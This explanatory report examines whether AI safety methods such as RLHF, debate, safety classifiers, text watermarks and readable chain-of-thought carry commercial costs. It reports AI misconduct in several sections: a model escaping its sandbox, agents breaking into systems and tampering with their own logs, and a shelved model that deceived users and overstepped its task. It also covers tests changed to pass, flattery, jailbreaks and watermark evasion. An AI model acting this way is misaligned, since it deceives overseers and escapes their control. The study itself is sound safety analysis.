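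In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors needed between half an hour and five hours to judge enough clips of a system's behaviour for it to learn a task, and they judged less than 1 percent of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip. People had to keep judging new clips during training, because otherwise the system could exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

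### InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it replied with ideas for three other stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to fix this.

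About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to predict the preferred answer in each pair with the 2017 formula. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers with a high value of

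r(answer) − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and p_old is the probability before reinforcement learning. The engineers choose the number β. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 times β. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model overrates.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. The final training stage for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers'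 tasks, aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. DeepMind and Anthropic were already training their own assistants in a similar way, and Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. A company that skipped RLHF would have been selling a model that most customers found harder to use.

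InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways. It made up information in 21 percent of answers that should have relied only on a supplied text, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But the method that companies were so keen to adopt was at first mainly a way to make models follow instructions. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness. InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

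### Training since then

Human comparisons are now only one of many sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company rewards, including correct answers, safe answers, answers that users like, and answers that follow its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. AI models do much of the rating. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against written principles. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer or run the code, so the reward needs no human opinion. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a successful recipe for training this way in January 2025.

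By 2026 the companies were running very large reinforcement learning stages in which models practise long tasks with tools. OpenAI now treats this stage as dangerous in itself, because a model can do damage while it practises. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a leading model.

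### Three alignment taxes

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Jan Leike, who co-led the team that built InstructGPT, wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax, the burden of making an AI system aligned, into three kinds.

| Tax | What it measures | For InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability that the model loses, or the extra computing needed to make up for the loss | Lower scores on some question-answering and translation tests, mostly repaired by mixing in ordinary text during training |
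| Development | Staff time, computing and payments to raters | Perhaps 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3 |
| Time to deployment | The delay between a finished pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one | About nine months at first, later about three |

An aligned model has a performance tax of 100 percent if it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch from one company's model to another's. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Both competitors became more popular. Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free.

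The time tax has since become more visible. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28.

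### When alignment pays for itself

If an alignment technique improves the product, companies will adopt it without any pressure. Supporters call this a negative alignment tax. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* uses RLHF as its main example, arguing that competition required the leading companies to adopt it, whether or not they cared about alignment. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models". In that paper, RLHF made small models worse at standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well or better with it.

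AE Studio does alignment research and was seeking public and private money to expand it, so it stood to gain from the argument. It also concedes that not every technique will have a negative alignment tax. But its account of why RLHF spread is convincing, and suggests a sensible strategy for researchers, which is to look for safety methods that customers would want anyway.

"RLHF" includes both training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse some requests. InstructGPT's popularity showed that customers want a model that follows instructions, but they may not want one that turns down requests. Leike pointed out that the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 left out content restrictions, which could carry a positive alignment tax if the model also refused legitimate requests. A company could therefore keep the instruction training and drop the training to refuse.

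Researchers can also mistake general progress for progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used results on ordinary tests to give each of dozens of models a single score for general capability, then checked how closely various safety scores followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues had used TruthfulQA as evidence for InstructGPT. A company could therefore improve such a score just by training a more capable model and present the result as a safety achievement. Other safety scores, such as those for resisting users who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, did not rise with capability in the same way.

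The first group of scores still has value, since a model that repeats fewer myths is better for everyone, but companies would make that improvement anyway. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not come with greater capability, which are the least likely to have a negative tax.

### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

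OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

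OpenAI had not wanted its model to flatter users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that a section of the Model Spec was about avoiding flattery. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". Ouyang and colleagues had warned of a version of this problem in 2022, when they wrote that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

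The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a model worse for the people who approve of it. It also shows that the market can correct an obvious case, since public ridicule helped make the problem impossible to ignore. Milder flattery is more likely to last. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

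Like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, users cannot easily check the quality of what they are paying for. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel can tell whether the answer is pleasant, but may never find out whether the advice was good.

### Debate

RLHF relies on people recognising the better answer, which becomes harder as models take on work that their raters do not understand. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Suppose one system claims that a 10,000-line program is safe, and the other points to a line that copies text without checking its length. The judge can check that line without reading the rest. Honesty would be the winning strategy if refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

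The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. A weak judge, a small AI model, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59 percent of the digits when the pixels were random and 89 percent when two debaters had chosen them to support rival answers. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested language models on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 percent correctly with a debate and 60 percent without help.

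The debaters in that experiment could quote from a text hidden from the judge, an ideal situation for debate. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks with AI judges. The judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when they had the same information as the debaters, they did not reliably do better with debate than when answering alone.

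Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds when the AI system is much more capable than its overseer. When the system was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating, the overseer succeeded in 52 percent of debates, compared with 9 to 14 percent of the time in three other oversight games. Debate did far better than the alternatives, but a check that fails about half the time is too unreliable for a dangerous system. Another unsolved problem is that a dishonest debater may build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows there is a mistake but cannot find it. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute sketched a full safety argument based on debate and treated this as one of the open problems to solve first.

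Nobody has shown that debate works for the hard questions it was designed for, so its case differs from that of a working privacy tool that loses to a profitable tracker. Commercial pressure may still be part of the reason debate lost to RLHF. As in Arthur's model, debate may look worse partly because it is less developed, and companies had little reason to develop it while ordinary ratings still gave them better products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to supervise very capable AI, and it dissolved the team less than a year later.

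Companies did adopt a simpler, related method. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, so that human raters would miss fewer of them. Such a critic improves the training data immediately.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification builds a capable system through many small steps that people can check. Suppose Ana has to judge whether a long contract is fair. She splits the task into smaller questions, such as whether the penalties are normal for the industry, and gives each to a copy of a weak AI model. She combines the answers, and the model then learns to produce her final judgment directly. The improved model answers the smaller questions in the next round, so Ana can take on harder tasks.

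*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned to solve them without seeing correct answers to the full problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a related plan, in which people judge hard tasks with help from AI systems they have already trained on easier ones.

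OpenAI tried a more realistic version in 2021. A model summarised sections of a book, then summarised the summaries until a single summary covered the whole book. People could check each step without reading the whole book. About 5 percent of the book summaries were as good as those written by people, but most were clearly worse.

Supporters of amplification assume that people can split a hard question into easier ones without losing anything needed to answer it. But a contract may be unfair because of how two distant clauses interact, and someone checking one clause at a time would miss this. Experiments have not established how often such failures happen, so amplification, like debate, remains unproven at scale.

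Companies have nevertheless adopted half of this method. In the research tool that Anthropic launched in 2025, a lead model divides a question among several others and combines what they find. Anthropic reported that the tool used about 15 times as much computing as an ordinary chat, but sold it anyway because the answers were much better and customers were paying for capability. Companies have not adopted the half meant for safety, in which a person can check every step and the next model learns only from checked work.

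### Models built to be interpretable

A language model's abilities are spread across billions of numbers, which researchers usually try to interpret after training. They could instead build the model so that people can follow its workings from the start.

In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced almost all the connections in a small model to be zero, so that each part was connected to only a few others. They could then find the exact mechanism behind a simple behaviour. For example, the model has to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A handful of parts detected the opening mark, recorded its type and copied it to the end. The mechanisms in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

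However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Leike thought a tax of 10 percent might be too much for the market. No company could afford to build its leading model with a hundred times the computing, however much its executives cared about safety.

Other designs may sacrifice much less capability. In February 2026 the startup Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters whose predictions pass through concepts that people can inspect. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, told TechCrunch that it had about 90 percent of the capability of existing models. That figure is the company's own, and the leading models are far larger. If someone reproduces the result at the size of the leading models and companies still don't adopt the design, that will be a much clearer case of a safer design losing for commercial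 reasons.

### Making safety classifiers cheaper

RLHF can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Anthropic added a separate defence made up of two classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer as it appears and can stop it midway. To train them, Anthropic's engineers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had an AI model generate thousands of examples of each kind.

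*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against jailbreaks that cut the success rate of a set of artificial attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, and the model refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests. In a public test in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of the defence, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every level.

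Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. No law required this, but the company's own published safety policy called for stronger protection once it could no longer rule out that a model would help people make such weapons. Outsiders got almost all the benefit, since few paying customers want this information and anyone might be a victim. If the deployed version cost about as much as the tested one, Anthropic accepted a tax well above the level that Leike had thought might be prohibitive.

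In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a version that needs much less computation. A simple detector reads the language model's internal signals while it writes, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has to calculate them anyway. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the detector because a suspicious conversation goes to a larger classifier instead of being refused immediately. The whole system adds about 1 percent to the computation required and refuses about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. Research on interpreting ordinary models helped make this possible, even though interpretable designs have not been widely adopted.

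Anthropic deployed the defence while it still added 24 percent to computing requirements, which gave its engineers a strong reason to reduce that overhead. A competitor that rejected the defence at 24 percent has a much weaker excuse at 1 percent. However, the classifiers guard against only a narrow set of harms and do nothing to stop a model from pursuing the wrong aims.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

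OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the newer model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately.

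By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But OpenAI had released three other models that month, so it still had new products to sell. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

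OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold the model as well as to release it. A business that gives an AI system access to its email and files does not want the system to exceed its instructions and hide what it did, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model. The company was also under scrutiny after the sandbox escape. The decision to withhold the model is therefore weaker evidence of commercial sacrifice than Anthropic's classifiers, which protect people who are not customers.

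OpenAI's response in September 2026 was still a clear change from April 2025, when it released the flattering update because users liked it and testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong. After that mistake, the company promised to let problems such as deception block a release even when user tests looked good. This time it had specific tests for the behaviour and acted on them.

Those tests can catch only what a model does during testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the earlier model, warns that not observing failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI can observe this only while a model's written reasoning stays readable.

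## Watermarks for AI-written text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in an AI model's choice of words, which lets a detector recognise the text later. Like Anthropic's classifiers, it mainly helps people who are not the model's customers, such as teachers assessing essays and readers checking where an article came from. OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT by about 2023 but did not release it. Google added one to its Gemini assistant in 2024. OpenAI did not announce one for ChatGPT until October 2026, after the European Union had made marking AI-written text compulsory.

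### Counting green words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, then draws one at random according to those odds. A watermark interferes with the draw. The French AI company Mistral, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, outlines an early method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. With whole words in place of tokens, it works like this:

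1. The software combines a secret key with the previous word to sort the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red". The split changes at every step and looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The software makes green words slightly more likely. Suppose the model has written "The weather will be" and rates "warm" and "mild" equally. If only "mild" is green, the software might multiply its weight by 1.86, which raises its chance from 50 to 65 percent.
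3. The detector uses the key to rebuild the split at each word and counts the green words.

People who write without the key pick green words about half the time. In 200 words they would use about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07. If a text has 130 green words, its score is

(130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.2

Fewer than one human text in 50,000 would score this high by chance. Longer texts give clearer results, as the table shows for a model that picks green words 65 percent of the time.

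| Words | Green words expected by chance | Green words in marked text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 6.0 |

The method works only where more than one word could come next. After "The capital of France is", the model has to write "Paris", whatever the word's colour. Mathematics and computer code contain many places where only one continuation is correct, so they carry a weaker mark.

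Editing removes the mark from more words than it changes. Suppose someone replaces a random quarter of the 200 words. The detector needs the previous word to rebuild each split, so a word keeps its mark only if both it and the word before it are unchanged. About 56 percent of the words meet that condition (0.75 × 0.75), so the surplus of green words falls from 30 to about 17, and the score falls to 2.4. If the split depended on the previous four words, only 24 percent of the surplus would remain (0.75⁵). The score would then be 1.0, which about one human text in six reaches by chance.

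Engineers may still prefer the longer context, because it makes the secret lists harder to work out and the mark harder to forge. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found this trade-off across the available methods. Marks that nobody can forge are easy to remove, and marks that survive heavy editing are open to "spoofing". For example, someone could add "not" to a chatbot's medical advice, and the detector would still attribute the dangerous version to the company.

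### Keeping the model's odds

Favouring green words pushes the model away from words it would otherwise have chosen, which could make its writing worse. Later methods keep each word's odds the same and replace the randomness used to choose between them. Mistral compares this to writing down heads and tails with a secret formula instead of tossing a coin. The list looks random, but whoever has the formula can recognise it. A stretch of 12 tosses would match by chance once in 4,096 times. A model can likewise draw its words with numbers calculated from a secret key. But the same key and the same preceding words always produce the same draw, so the model may repeat itself when people ask it the same question.

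Google's method, SynthID-Text, draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. In each round, the key gives every candidate a secret score, and the candidate with the higher score wins. The detector then checks whether the words in a text have unusually high scores. According to Google, the model needs no extra training, and the detector can return "uncertain" as well as yes or no.

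Google announced its SynthID watermark for text in May 2024 and used it in Gemini, although no law required this. In a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some people still complained in August 2026 that watermarks degrade AI writing, but that experts rejected the claim.

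### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a watermark for GPT models in 2022, while working at OpenAI. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* reprints part of his description, in which he hoped the method could be "rolled out with future GPT releases". He also acknowledged that a user could defeat the watermark by having another AI paraphrase the text.

On August 4, 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had debated the project for about two years and that the watermark had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," a person familiar with it said (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). The newspaper also reported that internal documents rated the method 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, but almost any watermark works well on a long enough text that nobody has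 edited.

The newspaper also described two surveys from April 2023, which Willison (2024) quotes in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69 percent of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

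OpenAI responded by updating an earlier blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), as The Decoder (2024) reported. The company confirmed that it had a "highly accurate" watermarking method that could withstand limited paraphrasing. But users could remove the mark by translating the text or rewording it with another AI model. They could also ask ChatGPT to put a symbol between every two words and then delete the symbols, which would leave the detector with the wrong preceding words. OpenAI concluded that evading the watermark was "trivial" for bad actors.

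OpenAI was also worried that watermarks would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Detectors that guess from style can be wrong about whether someone used AI, and OpenAI withdrew one in 2023 because it was inaccurate. A watermark detector would usually be right that someone had used ChatGPT, but readers might wrongly treat this as cheating. One commenter on Language Log described a professor, fluent in English but not a native speaker, who had ChatGPT draft routine emails and then corrected them. Those emails would have carried the same watermark as an essay that a student had copied from ChatGPT.

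OpenAI's third concern was that even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them across a large volume of text. It was more interested in signed metadata attached to a file, which would produce no false alarms. But metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email or an essay. OpenAI also said it had prioritised marking images and audio, which were widely considered riskier than text.

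OpenAI's explanation left out its user survey. Willison thought competition was the main reason for the decision. Several companies offered capable models, so a student who wanted to cheat could switch to one without a watermark. The first company to add a watermark would lose customers without stopping much cheating. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, so the 30 percent figure is a poor forecast, but OpenAI still had reason to take a possible loss of that size seriously.

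### The European rule

Those users objected to a watermark that a rival did not have, but a law can require every company to use one. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a way machines can detect. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the duty also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Companies must mark summaries and substantial rewrites, but not translations or grammar corrections.

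The Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. Puccetti concluded that no single method met all these requirements, although marking used little computing power compared with generating the text and did not significantly reduce its quality.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on June 10, 2026 to help companies comply. Under the code, companies should generally use at least two kinds of mark, but a watermark alone is enough for plain text, which cannot carry metadata. Texts under 200 tokens (about 150 words) need no watermark, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to the code by August, Information Age reported.

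Each company's detector recognises only that company's mark, so anyone checking a text of unknown origin may have to try several detectors. If a teacher ran an essay a student wrote without AI through ten independent detectors, each with a 1 percent rate of false alarms, the chance of at least one false match would be almost 10 percent. Companies that sign the code must make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They could do this with a shared detector or with a public signal showing which detector to use.

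The marking duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new AI systems. Lawmakers gave systems already on the market until December 2.

### What OpenAI built for Europe

On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), the company presented textGrain as a response to the AI Act and described text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". It planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers anywhere could switch the watermark on for some models, but OpenAI left it off by default outside the EU, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

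The new method is designed to avoid the repetition that a secret key can cause. Its lead author, Xiang Li, gave a Chinese newspaper an example about the weather (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30 percent, so the average over all the keys is still 50 percent. With any one key, one word is more likely, but the model can still produce either, so its answers vary. OpenAI's engineers set a limit on how much the watermark may reduce this variation. A higher limit makes the text easier to detect but the answers less varied.

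OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked texts and measured how often it found the mark. The table combines figures from Rijo and 樊.

| Text | Editing | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | None | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | None | About 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | None | 92% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | Synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
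| Editing test, 400 tokens | Synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |

Detection was substantially worse for mathematics.

A university might have 10,000 essays of about 400 tokens each, of which ChatGPT wrote 1,000. If nobody edited the ChatGPT essays, the detector would catch about 920 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so about one accusation in eleven would be false. If the students who used ChatGPT had replaced a quarter of the words, the detector would catch only 170 of their essays but still flag the same 90 human ones, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

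OpenAI restricts the detector to researchers and expert organisations that apply and are approved, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, without identifying the user or revealing the conversation. By contrast, anyone can check whether an image or audio clip came from OpenAI's tools (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The error rates justify some caution with text, but the restriction also prevents ordinary teachers from checking essays. Ball criticises the European rule more generally for relying on detectors that most people cannot access (*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026).

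### The December deadline

The extra time for older systems ended on December 2, 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it finished marking ChatGPT's text in the EU by then. A company guide updated on November 6 described the work as still in progress (Timewell, 2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after the duty took effect for new systems and a month before it announced any text watermark. It may have counted ChatGPT as an existing system even though the model inside it was new. Anthropic promised that every Claude model it launched in the EU on or after August 2 would mark its text from the day of release.

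Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID, also went further than the law by marking text worldwide. By early December it had added watermarks to many older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On some of them the mark is unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic also restricts access to its detector, but educational organisations can apply to use it. The company warns that a mark does not prove Claude was the original author, because people also use Claude to proofread or summarise their own work.

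Mistral published a watermark on the day of the deadline. In its tests on 256-token texts, the detector found 91 to 95 percent of marked responses with a false-alarm target of 0.1 percent, better than SynthID-Text and textGrain. At that rate, the university would wrongly flag 9 human essays instead of 90. However, Mistral was testing its own product, and detection rates on fresh output don't measure how well the mark survives editing. *TextSeal2* (2026) presented another new method in October, so three appeared within about two months, just as companies needed them. Text watermarks may have been weak in 2024 partly because few companies had a reason to improve them.

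### Commercial caution or a weak tool

OpenAI's technical objections were sound, and its own measurements from 2026 support them. A watermark that mostly disappears after light rewording is a poor way to catch a determined cheat, and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high to justify punishing a student on the basis of a watermark detection alone.

A watermark can be less reliable and still be useful for other purposes. A researcher estimating how much of a website is AI-written can correct for known error rates across thousands of pages, and many people who post AI text never edit it, which leaves the watermark intact. Google considered a text watermark useful enough to deploy in 2024 despite similar weaknesses. OpenAI could also have released its watermark then with a restricted detector, as it did two years later.

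OpenAI's decision to mark text by default only in the EU fits a commercial explanation, since the law there also applies to its rivals. It also fits the company's explanation that starting in one region gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Anthropic marks text worldwide, so at least one competitor was willing to go further, but Anthropic depends more on business customers, who have less reason than students to fear a detector.

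The watermark was therefore too weak to catch cheats, the use that attracted the most attention, but good enough for some other uses. Fear of losing users was probably part of the reason OpenAI didn't release it for those uses, though nobody outside the company has shown how much weight its executives gave the survey. The European rule reduces that fear but does not remove it, because some rivals publish models that people can run on their own computers. The AI Act covers those models too, but a watermark like SynthID-Text is part of the software that picks the words, so anyone running such a model can leave it out.

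## Readable reasoning and designs that hide it

Most leading AI models work through hard problems in words, called a chain of thought, before answering. People and other AI models can read the chain of thought for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. Companies adopted it because it made models more capable, so its safety benefit came without an alignment tax. A rival design does more of the reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can reliably read. That design may prove cheaper, and OpenAI reportedly used a mild form of it in GPT-6 Astra.

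### Why models write notes to themselves

For each token it writes, a language model sends its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does some calculation and passes the result on. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in a single pass. Instead, they write down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

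Suppose Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens, gives away 5 pens and asks a model how many are left. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", uses the 12 to write "12 − 5 = 7", and answers 7. A modern model could do this sum in one pass through its layers, but not a proof of several hundred steps. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can do up to 100,000 layers of calculation in a row, and it writes a readable token after every 100 layers.

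Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls this readability "an accidental safety benefit". Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested how useful it was by having GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, on programming tasks. GPT-4o looked for cheating, such as changing the tests that a program was supposed to pass. It could catch far more cheating by reading the reasoning than by watching only what o3-mini did. Developers can therefore use an older model, which they understand better, to monitor a newer one.

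Investigators have also used chains of thought after a real incident. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent several days in the summer of 2026 breaking into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, helped investigate and said in comments reprinted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The agents had tampered with some records of their actions, so those records alone would have been unreliable.

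### Reasoning in vectors

A model represents information as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. At the end of each pass, it uses its last vector, the hidden state, to pick a token, which discards most of the information in the vector. GPT-2, a small early model, chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries at most 16 bits of information. Its hidden state has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, although the model cannot make full use of all those bits.

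Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tried keeping the vector. Their method, which they developed at Meta and named Coconut, would handle Ana's question like this:

1. The model reads the question and calculates a hidden state as usual.
2. Without picking a token, it feeds the hidden state back in as the next input.
3. It repeats this a set number of times. Each repetition is a "continuous thought".
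4. It switches back to words and writes "7".

The model first learns from solutions written out by people or other models. The engineers then replace the written steps with continuous thoughts, one at a time, until no written steps remain.

Coconut can use less compute than written reasoning because the model has to run a full pass for every written token, including words like "so" and "therefore" that contribute little to the answer. If a written solution takes 24 tokens and a hidden one takes 8 continuous thoughts, the hidden one needs a third of the passes. A continuous thought can also represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written solution has to spell out one.

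Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2. On logic puzzles that required searching for the right route, it got 97 percent right, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning, and used less than a third as many tokens. On school mathematics problems, it got only 34 percent right, compared with 43 percent for written reasoning. Coconut is also slow to train, because the computer has to calculate continuous thoughts one after another. The words of a written solution are available in advance, so the computer can process them all at the same time.

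Later methods narrowed the gap. CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of another model that writes out its steps (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). In June 2026, Fan, Svete and Lee presented LOTUS in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. They believe it is the first hidden-reasoning method to match written reasoning in a model with three billion parameters, and its thinking phase was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster.

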